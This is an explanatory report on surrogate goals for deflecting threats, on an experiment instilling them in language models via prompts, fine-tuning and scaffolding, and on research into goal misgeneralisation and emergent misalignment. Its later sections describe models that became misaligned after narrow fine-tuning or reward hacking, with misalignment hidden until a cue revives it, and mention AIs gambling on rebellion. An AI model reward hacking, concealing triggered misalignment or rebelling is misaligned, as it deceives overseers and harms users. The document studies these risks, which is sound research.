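Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal similar to the original one, so that changes in circumstances make both easier or harder to threaten together. More ambitiously, a designer could specify a function that assigns a suitable surrogate goal to each environment. If the surrogate threat is to burn money, some of this adjustment is automatic, because the threatener can burn exactly as much as the default threat would have cost it in cash. Legal risk and reputational damage are harder to match.

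When there are several targets, it matters whether they choose the same surrogate goal. Alice's relatives also want her to live, so a threat to her life puts pressure on the whole family. If each of them adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on her, so Bob may still prefer to threaten her life. If people whose concerns only partly overlap adopt the same surrogate goal, some of them may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted others. Baumann proposes a mapping that preserves the distances between goals, so that agents with similar original goals have similar surrogate goals. It is unclear how agents would agree on such a mapping, and some would have reason to depart from it, such as by choosing an uncommon goal that attracts fewer threats.

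An agent might try to avoid specifying these details by caring about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work everything out. But threateners can't target a goal that nobody has identified, so they might go back to threatening the original goal unless they could work out the ideal surrogate goal themselves.

### Concession equivalence

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes the desired result by the target's behaviour. The cost ratio *r* is the threatener's cost of executing the default threat divided by its cost of executing the surrogate threat. A target is *r*-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, it is as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would cost the threatener *r* times as much to execute. If *r* is very slightly above 1, the agenda calls the target concession-equivalent.

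Suppose the business owner's rival could spend $100 on advertisements. With *r* = 1, his agent must be as likely to give in when she threatens to burn $100 as when she threatens to run the advertisements. With *r* = 2, a threat to burn $50 must have the same effect, so she saves $50 whenever the agent refuses and she carries out the threat. A higher ratio can compensate threateners for the risk of making a surrogate threat when they aren't sure that the agent takes such threats seriously.

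This condition is strict because it must hold "for any demand". An agent that gives in equally often to both kinds of threat only on average might give in too rarely to surrogate threats with large demands and too often to those with small ones. Threateners with large demands would then go back to default threats, and those with small demands would get more than before. The condition is lenient in another respect, because it only concerns responses to threats, so an agent can satisfy it without disliking burned money in any other situation.

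A ratio slightly above 1 gives the threatener a reason to switch to the surrogate threat, as in Clifton's toy game. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention making the agent less likely to give in to default threats. But some threateners will overlook the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and the agent will then respond to them differently than its principal would have wanted. Oesterheld and colleagues instead aim for equal responses, partly because they expect this to be harder and think their methods can easily be extended to the other version.

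### What the threatener knows and the designer doesn't

Baumann observes that if everyone knew how attractive each threat was, the surrogate goal would need only an infinitesimal advantage. But threateners usually have private information, for example about how third parties would react if they carried out a threat. The designer may therefore expect the surrogate threat to be more attractive to the threatener, who actually finds the default threat more attractive and makes that one instead.

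This problem is hard to avoid because threats may work only when there is private information. In the model from *Surrogate goals and private information*, if everyone knows that the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat, the target can safely refuse. The target has reason to give in only because it can't tell whether the threatener would benefit from carrying it out, for instance by gaining a reputation for ruthlessness.

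Let θₒ be the threatener's payoff from executing the default threat and θₛ its payoff from executing the surrogate threat. The threatener knows both numbers and chooses the surrogate threat if θₛ is greater than θₒ. Let *p* be the probability that it executes a threat and *T* the harm from an executed default threat. The surrogate goal then saves the target, on average,

*p* · *T* · P(θₛ > θₒ).

It also weakens the target's bargaining position, which costs it, on average,

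(α/2) · E[max(θₛ − θₒ, 0)],

where α is the credibility of the threat and the factor α/2 comes from the bargaining formula given earlier.

In the model's example, both payoffs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the surrogate threat's average payoff is higher by μ. The model's formulas give these values.

| Advantage of the surrogate threat (μ) | Share of threats deflected | Threatener's average saving |
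|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 92% | 2.05 |
| 3 | 98% | 3.01 |

Even if the two threats cost the threatener the same on average (μ = 0), the target loses some bargaining power. The threatener makes the surrogate threat only when it costs less, which saves the threatener 0.56 on average, and half of all threats still target the original goal. Raising μ from 1 to 2 deflects another 16 per cent of threats, and raising it from 2 to 3 deflects only another 6 per cent, but each step increases the threatener's saving by between 0.85 and 0.96. *Surrogate goals and private information* concludes that a surrogate goal cannot both deflect most threats and keep the loss of bargaining power arbitrarily small.

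Whether the goal is worthwhile then depends on how bad an executed default threat would be. The benefit exceeds the loss if *pT* is greater than about 0.56α at μ = 0, or about 1.1α at μ = 2. The unit here is the standard deviation of the threatener's payoff. If people's lives are at stake and the uncertainty concerns modest sums of money, *T* is so large that the goal is worthwhile even with a generous margin. A shopkeeper who risks losing a few customers might do better without a surrogate goal.

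The threatener may also be uncertain about the target, for example if it has often seen the target defend its original goal but never seen it respond to a surrogate threat. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) models this with a threatener that estimates how vulnerable each goal is to threats. A risk-neutral threatener will threaten the surrogate goal if it looks even slightly more vulnerable on average, while a risk-averse one needs a larger difference.

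In one of Baumann's examples, the threatener gets 1 − 1/*x* from threatening a goal with vulnerability *x*, so it does very badly if *x* is close to zero and gains little from very high values. If it knows the vulnerability of the original goal exactly, and the logarithm of its estimate for the surrogate goal is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, Baumann's condition implies that the surrogate goal must look more vulnerable on average by a factor of at least e^(σ²), which is 1.28 if σ is 0.5 and 2.72 if σ is 1. For a threatener whose payoff is the square root of *x*, and who is therefore less averse to risk, these factors are only 1.06 and 1.28. Baumann leaves open whether real threateners resemble the more cautious one. He also suspects that a designer can raise the threatener's average estimate more easily than reduce its uncertainty, which depends on how well the target can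 prove what it cares about.

### A constructed example

This constructed example uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A threatener demands something worth 10 to the principal. The principal's agent gives in to default threats with probability *p* = 0.6 and to surrogate threats with probability *q*. The principal loses 100 if the threatener carries out a default threat and nothing if it carries out a surrogate threat. The threatener always makes one of the two threats and always carries it out if the agent refuses. It loses the same amount by carrying out either threat, so it chooses the one more likely to succeed. It observes *q* and chooses the surrogate threat if *q* is at least 0.6.

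Without a surrogate goal, the principal's expected loss is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. With *q* = 0.6 it falls to 6, because only concessions now cause a loss. With *q* = 0.7 it is 7, so an agent that gives in slightly too readily adds only a little to the loss. With *q* = 0.55, however, the threatener keeps to the default threat and the loss is still 46, so an agent that gives in slightly too rarely provides no benefit.

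This changes which value of *q* a designer should aim for if they can't set it exactly. Suppose the actual value differs from the intended one by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Intended *q* | Chance that the threatener makes the default threat | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50% | 26.2 |
| 0.65 | 16% | 12.9 |
| 0.70 | 2.3% | 7.9 |
| 0.73 | 0.5% | 7.5 |
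| 0.80 | less than 0.01% | 8.0 |

Aiming at exactly 0.6 loses half of the possible benefit, while aiming at 0.73, close to the best choice, keeps nearly all of it. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the designer could aim at about 0.84 and still reduce the expected loss to about 8.7. A designer therefore doesn't need much precision against a threatener that is sure to make some threat, if it knows roughly how large its errors are and leaves enough room for them.

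The margin does more harm if some threateners are hesitant. Suppose a threatener gains 10 from a concession and loses 16 by executing a threat. If the agent gives in 60 per cent of the time, a threat is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 16 = −0.4, so this threatener makes none. At 73 per cent, a surrogate threat is worth 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 16 = 2.98, so the threatener makes it and the principal loses 7.3 on average instead of nothing. Allowing for errors, a designer that aims at 0.73 saves the principal about 38.5 with each determined threatener and loses it about 7.2 with each hesitant one. The surrogate goal still benefits the principal overall unless hesitant threateners outnumber determined ones by more than five to one.

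Precision is valuable mainly because it makes this margin unnecessary. Setting *q* at exactly 0.6 modestly reduces the agent's loss to a determined threatener, from 7.5 to 6, and gives hesitant threateners no new reason to act. Raising the cost ratio *r* does not solve the problem, because with *q* at 0.6 a surrogate threat is worth 6 − 6.4/*r* to the hesitant threatener, which is positive once *r* exceeds about 1.07.

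The designer could instead create the margin by lowering *p*, as in the variant that Oesterheld and colleagues mention. If the agent gives in to default threats 47 per cent of the time and the designer aims at 0.6 for surrogate threats, the margin is again 0.13. The principal's expected loss to a determined threatener is about 6.2, and the hesitant one stays away if *q* is on target. But if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal, the principal's expected loss is now 0.47 × 10 + 0.53 × 100 = 57.7 instead of 46. Threateners also do slightly worse than before the surrogate goal existed whenever *q* turns out below 0.6, so the change is no longer quite neutral towards them.

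The sudden jump from 6 to 46 depends on the threatener observing *q* exactly. A threatener that has to estimate *q* will sometimes make the default threat even though *q* is high enough. If its estimates also have a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of a default threat at an intended *q* of 0.73 rises from 0.5 to 3.3 per cent, so the designer needs a larger margin.

The difference between giving in too rarely and too often also matters for measuring success. Oesterheld and colleagues mainly use the average squared difference between the agent's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat and its original chance of giving in to the default threat. This is a natural measure of equal treatment, but it penalizes errors in both directions equally. In the constructed example, an agent that gives in 5 percentage points too rarely leaves its principal 40 worse off than a perfect agent would, while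 one that gives in 5 points too often leaves its principal only 0.5 worse off.

### Kinds of error

A surrogate goal can go wrong in its strength, in what it covers, or in its effect on the original goal. The table shows how each error might appear in the business owner's agent, which should treat burned money as it treats hostile advertising.

| Error | What the agent does | Consequence for the owner |
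|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Gives in less readily to a threat to burn money | Rivals still threaten to advertise |
| Too strong | Gives in more readily to a threat to burn money | He concedes more and attracts new threats |
| Too broad | Reacts to other kinds of waste, or to money burned for other reasons | He wastes resources and is open to more kinds of threat |
| Too narrow | Ignores some ways of destroying money | Rivals limited to those ways still threaten to advertise |
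| Damaging to the original goal | Protects the business less well than before | He may be worse off than without a surrogate goal |

If the surrogate goal is too weak, the owner only misses out on the benefit, as long as the agent still responds to default threats as it did before. But making the goal too strong can leave him worse off, especially if few rivals would have threatened him in the first place.

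How broad a surrogate goal is depends partly on how the agent interprets words. Oesterheld and colleagues noticed that some language models took "burning money" as a metaphor for wasting it and therefore gave in to some pointless threats, so they had to clarify the instruction. One of their examples of a pointless threat is to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. If an agent treats this as equivalent to burning $100, the threatener loses less by carrying out the threat, because it has the pizzas afterwards. A goal that is too broad can therefore also favor threateners.

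A surrogate goal that is too narrow is less of a problem than one that is too broad, because threateners can adapt to it. If the agent recognises only threats to burn banknotes and ignores threats to shred them, a rival who knows this can threaten to burn them. The narrow definition fails only with rivals who find burning impossible or impractical, or who don't know which threats the agent recognises. A designer who is unsure how broadly to define the goal should therefore usually define it narrowly, as long as every likely threatener has some practical threat that the definition covers.

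Damage to the original goal is the most serious error, because it can affect the owner even if nobody makes a surrogate threat. An agent might come to regard all threats as a kind of game and give in less often to real ones, as in the variant where the loss from a default threat is 57.7 instead of 46. It might also close the owner's shop to stop a stranger from burning money. Neither mistake would show up in a test that only compared the agent's responses to surrogate threats with its earlier responses to default threats. A designer also has to check how the agent now responds to default threats and how it behaves when nobody is threatening it.

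## Instilling a surrogate goal in a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models act on a surrogate goal in what is, to their knowledge, the first experiment of its kind. Their models advise a user who receives a threat. The surrogate goal, like the business owner's, is to prevent the burning of money, but it covers only banknotes that belong to the threatener and that the threatener would burn to carry out a threat.

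Researchers compared four methods of giving a language model a surrogate goal. One describes the goal in a prompt, and another trains the model on examples. The other two rewrite the threat before the model decides how to respond.

### The scenarios

GPT-4 wrote 101 scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them. The suggested topics ranged from shoplifting to military coups. In one scenario, David runs a restaurant, and a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants him to buy an expensive listing in its online directory. In the default version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours that would cost the restaurant a stated sum. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn that sum. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat. In one about landing fees, an airline threatens to spend the money on cutting up pineapples that nobody will use. A model that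 gives in to the pointless threat has learned to take any odd threat seriously, which is not the purpose of a surrogate goal.

Before testing, Oesterheld and colleagues had to change how the models responded to ordinary threats. Some models never gave in, which makes a surrogate goal trivial because they already treat ordinary and surrogate threats alike. Others gave in too easily, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this is because pointless threats are rare in training text. If someone in such text demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the other person probably has some reason to mind.

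They therefore wrote a long task prompt telling the models to work only for their user, to ignore silly or empty threats, and to give in when refusing would risk overwhelming losses. The prompt made the models' responses more varied, so that there was behaviour for the surrogate goal to match. But it also means that the researchers partly created that behaviour. The developer of a working agent would have to match whatever the agent already does, including any unreasonable habits.

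To estimate how often a model gives in, they sampled 20 responses to each version of each scenario. If a model refused to discuss the threat at all, they asked again, up to 20 times for each response.

### Four methods

The simplest method adds about a page of instructions to the prompt. These explain the purpose of surrogate goals and tell the model to treat a threatener burning $1,000 the same as one spending $1,000 to harm the user. About twenty short examples show where the rule applies. It doesn't apply to a burning letter with $1,000 inside, because that isn't a threat, or to a threat to spend money on ice cream, even though that is coercive.

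The prompt contains no example responses to surrogate threats, because these are hard to write. The right response is a probability of giving in, not a fixed choice. If a model gives in to some default threat a quarter of the time, a single example can't convey that rate, and it is unclear whether four examples with one concession would. The right probability also varies between models, so each model would need its own examples.

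Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Ideally, one would adjust the model until it was as likely to give in to each surrogate threat as it originally was to give in to the default threat. This was impractical because companies don't reveal the necessary probabilities for most of their best models. Nobody can feasibly compute them for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, either, since a vast number of chains of reasoning can lead to the same decision.

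Oesterheld and colleagues used samples instead. In the most direct variant, they recorded GPT-3.5's reasoning and decision in response to a default threat, then trained it to produce the same text in response to the surrogate threat. The model thus learns to answer ScamCo's threat to burn money with reasoning it originally wrote about rumours. This worked surprisingly well, probably because the two threats are similar enough that the mismatch didn't confuse the model.

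Two other variants used training text from GPT-4, a stronger model. One used GPT-4's responses to default threats, and the other used its responses to surrogate threats when given the surrogate-goal prompt. GPT-4 may give in more or less often than the target behaviour requires, so the researchers discarded responses until the proportions were right. If the target is two concessions in ten, the training set for that scenario needs four refusals for every concession.

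All the variants also included default threats, to keep the model's responses to them unchanged, and pointless threats, to teach it not to give in to those. Each used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing. In a further run, all the training scenarios involved default threats that would be immoral to carry out, and none of the test scenarios did. This is a fairly mild change, since GPT-4 wrote both groups of scenarios from the same instructions.

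The third method is scaffolding, which is software around a model that controls what the model sees and what happens to its answers. It has three steps, each run in a separate context so that the model doesn't see the earlier steps.

1. The model checks whether the text contains a threat by someone to burn their own banknotes.
2. If it does, the model rewrites the text. It replaces the threat to burn money with a more ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount, and leaves everything else as it was.
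3. The model reads the rewritten text with the usual task prompt and decides whether to give in.

In one example in the translation prompt, a bestselling author threatens to burn $500,000 unless the publisher adds $300,000 to the budget for promoting the author's books. In the translated version, the author threatens to leave for another publisher, which would also cost the author $500,000.

The fourth method differs only in the second step, where a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 does the rewriting. It was trained on the surrogate and default versions of 71 scenarios, which left 30 for testing.

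### Measuring the match

The main measure is the average of (*q* − *p*)², introduced earlier, where *p* is the original model's chance of giving in to a default threat and *q* is the modified model's chance of giving in to the matching surrogate threat.

The researchers can't observe *p* and *q* directly, and the obvious estimate is too pessimistic. Suppose that both are exactly 0.5. With 20 responses to each threat, one sample might contain 8 concessions and the other 12. The squared difference between the observed rates would be 0.025 on average, which is what a real gap of 16 percentage points would produce. Oesterheld and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the part of the difference that they expect from chance:

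(*x̄* − *ȳ*)² − *s*ₓ²/*n* − *s*ᵧ²/*n*

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the observed rates, *s*ₓ² and *s*ᵧ² are the sample variances, and *n* is the number of responses to each threat. This estimate is right on average, but it can be negative when the observed rates are very close. A negative score therefore means the researchers found no sign of a difference, given the noise in their samples.

A true value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points, but the difference in a single scenario can be much larger. A model that matched perfectly in 99 scenarios and was off by 32 points in the hundredth would have almost the same score, and a threatener who knew about that scenario could exploit it.

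The other tests measure side effects. The researchers compared the models' responses to default threats before and after each intervention, and checked whether the models had become more likely to give in to pointless threats. They also used 1,216 scenarios without threats, in which the model could choose whether to prevent money from burning. The fire would be accidental in 950 of these, and in the other 266 someone planned to burn the money, often as performance art. Some scenarios were deliberately tricky, such as one in which a bush fire "threatens" a house full of cash.

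### Results

The table gives the results for three of the methods. Both ordinary scaffolding and scaffolding with the fine-tuned translator did better than the prompt at producing the desired responses to surrogate threats.

| Method | Match between surrogate and default threats | Effect on default threats | Pointless threats | Typical change in scenarios without threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Much worse than the others | Substantial unwanted changes | Inconsistent between models | A little over 5% with written reasoning, over 10% without |
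| Fine-tuning | Best | No detectable change | Generally good | About 9% |
| Scaffolding | Close second | No detectable change | Good | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

The prompt's poor performance is the most reliable of these findings because it was consistent across the models. It suggests that a model can have a clear explanation of a surrogate goal, with examples, and still fail to apply it precisely. The prompt even changed responses to default threats, although it included an explicit instruction to respond to them as before.

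The ranking of fine-tuning above scaffolding is less secure. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, the model on which scaffolding worked worst. GPT-3.5 refused to translate threats so often that they got results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. It presumably refused because the translation step requires a model to write a threat. The best evidence for scaffolding therefore comes from other models, and that for fine-tuning from a test on 32 scenarios.

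GPT-3.5 did better on every kind of measure when fine-tuned on its own responses than when fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses to the same kind of threat. The aim was to preserve the original behaviour, and training on GPT-4's responses probably also taught GPT-3.5 some of GPT-4's other habits. The result is unusual, since developers often improve a weaker model by training it on a stronger one's output.

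The 9 per cent change for fine-tuned models is hard to interpret because the measure squares the differences, which removes their sign. The models might have come to dislike burned money in general, in which case they would rescue it more often, or training might have disturbed their judgement in no particular direction. They also had the surrogate-goal prompt during this test, which could account for part of the change.

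The prompt was again the riskiest method on tests of general ability. The researchers used 350 mathematics problems, 164 programming tasks and 570 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Claude 3 Opus did much worse with the prompt, apparently because it more often refused to answer, while the similarly capable GPT-4 did no worse. Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect, though samples of this size could miss a small one.

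They also checked whether the surrogate goal had affected other values. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell only with the prompt, and only for a few models. In another test, they asked the models whether they agreed with statements typical of 22 personas, such as one that wants power. The answers hardly changed, but the models refused so many questions that only 197 of the 2,200 sampled statements were usable. Of these, 45 were about deferring to experts and none were about acquiring wealth, where a goal about money might be most likely to have an effect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the models' other goals were intact.

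### Matched responses and changed goals

A model can respond correctly to surrogate threats without caring about burned money. The Center on Long-Term Risk reserves the term "surrogate goal" for a change in preferences that makes the agent dislike the surrogate outcome for its own sake. Concession equivalence concerns only the agent's policy, but it is enough to deflect threats if threateners believe the agent will follow that policy.

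The experiment measured the model's policy, which does not establish what the model prefers. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the desired result as a behavioural equivalence, and compare it to the idea that a fair model should respond in the same way to analogous applicants from different groups. A hiring model could meet that standard without valuing fairness. Similarly, a model could give in equally often to both kinds of threat without having any preference about what happens to ScamCo's banknotes.

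Evidence of a goal would have to come from choices other than giving in or refusing. If David's agent cared about the money, it might offer a small payment to save some of it after refusing ScamCo's demand, or avoid dealing with companies that were likely to burn money. The tests without threats don't show whether a model has such a goal, because any change in behaviour counts as a defect in them. A model with a general dislike of burned money would probably do badly on these tests, while a perfect score could come from a model with a triggered goal or from one that had merely learned which answer to give.

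Fine-tuning is the method most likely to have changed what the model cares about, since it alters the model itself. But it could just as well have taught GPT-3.5 simply to answer threats to burn money as it used to answer other threats. Both would produce the same behavior in scenarios like those in training, but might produce different behavior elsewhere.

Scaffolding avoids this ambiguity because the model that decides how to respond never receives the surrogate threat. If ScamCo threatens to burn $5,000, the last step receives a text in which ScamCo threatens to spend $5,000 on spreading rumours. The model then responds as it ordinarily would to a threat against David's restaurant. If the first two steps work, the responses to the two threats match by construction. If there is no surrogate threat to detect, the model behaves as it did before, which explains why scaffolding had the fewest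 side effects. Scaffolding, which Oesterheld and colleagues judge the most promising method overall, therefore avoids the problem of instilling a goal.

### Where scaffolding can fail

Scaffolding requires accurate detection and translation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent gives in to default threats with probability 0.6, but its detector misses 5 per cent of surrogate threats and the agent ignores those. It then gives in to surrogate threats with probability 0.57. The squared error is only 0.0009, but a threatener who knew both probabilities would go back to making default threats. To leave a margin for such errors, the designer could have the translator slightly exaggerate the harm.

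Translation is harder because the translator has to decide which default threat a surrogate threat stands for. In the landing-fee scenario, the airline wants Miami's airport to cut its fees by $30,000. Its best threat is to cancel a route, which would cost the airline $100,000 and the airport $6.5 million. If the airline threatens to burn $100,000 instead, the agent should respond as if $6.5 million were at stake. A translator that replaced the burned money with $100,000 of hostile advertising would make the threat look far weaker, and the agent might refuse to cut the fees.

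The translator has a good chance of finding the right answer in this scenario because the text mentions the route and what it would cost the airline to cancel it. David's scenario likewise mentions the rumours before ScamCo makes any threat. Outside the experiment, an agent would often receive a threat to burn money without such context, and would have to work out what the threatener could otherwise have done with the same sum. Specifying a surrogate goal's strength therefore remains difficult, but the difficulty now arises in the translation step.

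The yes-or-no format also leaves out other responses to a threat. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a real target could, for example, run positive advertisements to counter negative ones. It isn't clear what the analogous response to burning money would be. With scaffolding, David's agent might plan a campaign against rumours that nobody intends to spread, and the software would need some way to turn this plan back into one that suited the actual threat. An agent that cared about the money itself could look for its own way to prevent the burning, so changing the agent's goal might work better here than a policy of matched responses.

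### What remains untested

Every surrogate threat in the experiment has one obvious counterpart among default threats, but real threats may not match up so clearly. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a default threat that would involve a third party, where a simple surrogate threat would not affect that party. A threatener might also threaten both goals at once, as Baumann feared. The detection prompt would probably catch such a combination because it tests whether a threat involves burning money, but the translation prompt only gives instructions for replacing one threat with another.

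The experiment also didn't include anyone who could choose between the two kinds of threat. The scenarios are fixed texts, so the results show how the models respond to surrogate threats but not whether threateners would start making them. A real threatener could also vary its wording until something worked. The scenarios have settings for an aggressive or subtle tone, and for a threatener who argues that burning money ought to matter to the target, but the published results don't use them. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work test this more directly by measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with each kind of threat.

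The models are also old. The paper appeared in April 2026, but it used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its fine-tuning took place in April 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes in detection and translation. It is harder to guess whether they would follow the surrogate-goal prompt more precisely, since they may also have more fixed ways of responding to threats. No replication on newer models seems to have appeared, and the later experiments by Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't involve language models.

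The closest thing to a follow-up is the Center on Long-Term Risk's plan to test whether current models understand SPIs and suggest them when they would clearly help. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. The organisation reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs even with plenty of background material. This matters more when a model has to apply a surrogate goal from a written explanation, because it then needs to understand at least part of the idea. A scaffolded model only has to recognise a threat to burn money, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to that.

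## Whether trained goals hold outside training

Fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it would to default threats, even in scenarios outside its training set, but those scenarios came from the same source as the training ones. The agent would also have to respond this way to threats written by a real threatener, and the training would have to leave its other behaviour unchanged. Most of the evidence on both points comes from attempts to train other goals and traits into language models.

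### Many goals fit the same training

Training adjusts a model according to how it behaves in the training cases, and several goals can produce the same behaviour in all of them. In a well-known example, recounted in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent playing a video game was rewarded only for collecting a coin. It learned to go to the end of the level instead, because during training this nearly always went together with collecting the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation: a system competently pursues a goal that served it well in training but is wrong in new situations, even though its designers specified the right one. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) collects other examples from several kinds of deep-learning system.

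*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same choices are best under both goals in every situation the environment contains. No number of examples from such an environment can distinguish the two goals.

Suppose a developer trains the business owner's agent until it treats a rival's threat to burn $100 exactly like her threat to spend $100 on hostile advertising. The agent may now dislike it when the rival burns money. But it may instead have learned to give in to any strange threat that mentions a sum of money, or it may give in out of caution because it thinks people who burn money are unpredictable. The pointless threats in the earlier experiment help to rule out an agent that gives in to anything strange. To detect an agent that gives in out of caution, the developer would need to test it with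 threats from rivals who are plainly harmless apart from the money they would burn. Each of these tests rules out some goals, but someone has to think of including it.

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) represent what people want as a collection of specific requirements. They treat alignment in general as the question of whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets others. They show how much independent testing is needed for rigorous evidence about the requirements someone has represented, but it remains an open problem to say when learning extends to unseen ones. A developer could therefore get good statistical evidence about listed kinds of threat, but not about a kind that nobody listed.

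A surrogate goal leaves more room for error than most goals in one respect, because concession equivalence only concerns how the agent responds to threats. The cautious agent has the wrong goal, but it still deflects threats until it meets a rival it knows to be harmless. It then gives in to her surrogate threats too rarely, so she goes back to threatening to advertise.

### Narrow training with broad effects

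Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behaviour can change how it behaves on many unrelated subjects. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that after this training GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the question's wording evoked a coding task.

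One explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give the responses in the training examples. An assistant that secretly writes insecure code is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant also gives bad medical advice. In support of this, Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment on their standard questions when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The code was the same, but the assistant no longer had to be malicious to write it. The model's earlier training also seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activations before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answer to a question would be afterward.

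Training examples for a surrogate goal would be odd rather than malicious. They would show an agent handing over its principal's money because a stranger threatens to burn her own. A model might infer from them that it is a gullible or timid assistant, and give in more often to default threats too. This is a conjecture, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 caused no detectable change of this kind. Still, given emergent misalignment, damage to the original goal is more likely than one would expect from such narrow training examples.

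Developers can limit these effects by mixing the problematic examples with harmless ones, or by training on harmless ones afterwards. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour or explains it, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behaviour. This result is close to what the designer of a surrogate goal wants, which is to add one behaviour without changing the rest.

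Dubiński and colleagues tested all three remedies and found that each can hide misalignment instead of removing it. They asked the models a standard set of questions, such as how to make money quickly, then repeated the questions with a cue that resembled the training examples.

| Training | Cue | Misaligned answers without cue | Misaligned answers with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | Answer formatted as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
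| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | Same | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Question framed as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |

The cue does not have to closely resemble the training examples. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the others were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Cues can also be hard to guess. After inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", some models adopted the unwanted character when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

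These results are partly encouraging for surrogate goals, because a triggered surrogate goal is a conditional behaviour, which fine-tuning evidently produces quite easily. But the developer doesn't choose the condition directly. If a poisoned fish recipe can affect a conversation about a fishing trip, training on threats to burn banknotes might affect conversations about house fires or bank robberies. The surrogate goal would then be too broad, and tests on unrelated subjects would miss the problem.

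Some changes to training reduce these hidden effects. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to tell obvious lies under an inoculation prompt, and used the same prompt as the cue. Misaligned answers fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent when the examples came from GPT-4.1 itself instead of another model. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples reduced misaligned answers from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. The GPT-4.1 result fits the earlier finding that GPT-3.5 learned the surrogate goal better from its own responses than from GPT-4's. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applied inoculation at an earlier stage of training and reduced misalignment outside the training domain from 41 to 17 per cent.

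The cues may also become easier to find. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revived a suppressed behaviour most strongly when they produced internal activations similar to those from the inoculation prompt. Similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording. A developer could use the same measure to look for situations in which a surrogate goal might appear without a threat.

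### From conversations to agents

The insecure-code experiments use small, artificial training sets, but similar effects have appeared in more realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored. According to Dubiński and colleagues' summary, the models became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then eliminated the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting worked better, reducing misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude.

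A surrogate goal taught in conversations may not hold when a model acts as an agent. The scenarios in the surrogate-goal experiment ask a model to advise a user about a threat described in a page or so of text. An agent running part of a business might meet the same threat in the middle of a long negotiation, while using tools and trying to finish another task. If the goal carries over to that setting as poorly as Anthropic's safety training did, it would be too weak where rivals actually make threats. Developers would then need to train on agentic tasks too, where each example takes longer to produce and the agent can respond in many more ways than giving in or refusing.

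### Setting a preference to the right strength

Most of this research concerns traits that developers want to minimise, whereas a surrogate goal has to have a particular strength. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. It tried to give models a set degree of risk aversion, in order to make misaligned AIs safer. An AI that prefers a modest payment to a small chance of a huge gain could be paid to cooperate with people instead of gambling on rebellion. Like a surrogate goal, this risk aversion is an extra preference that developers add as insurance, and it must be neither too strong nor too weak.

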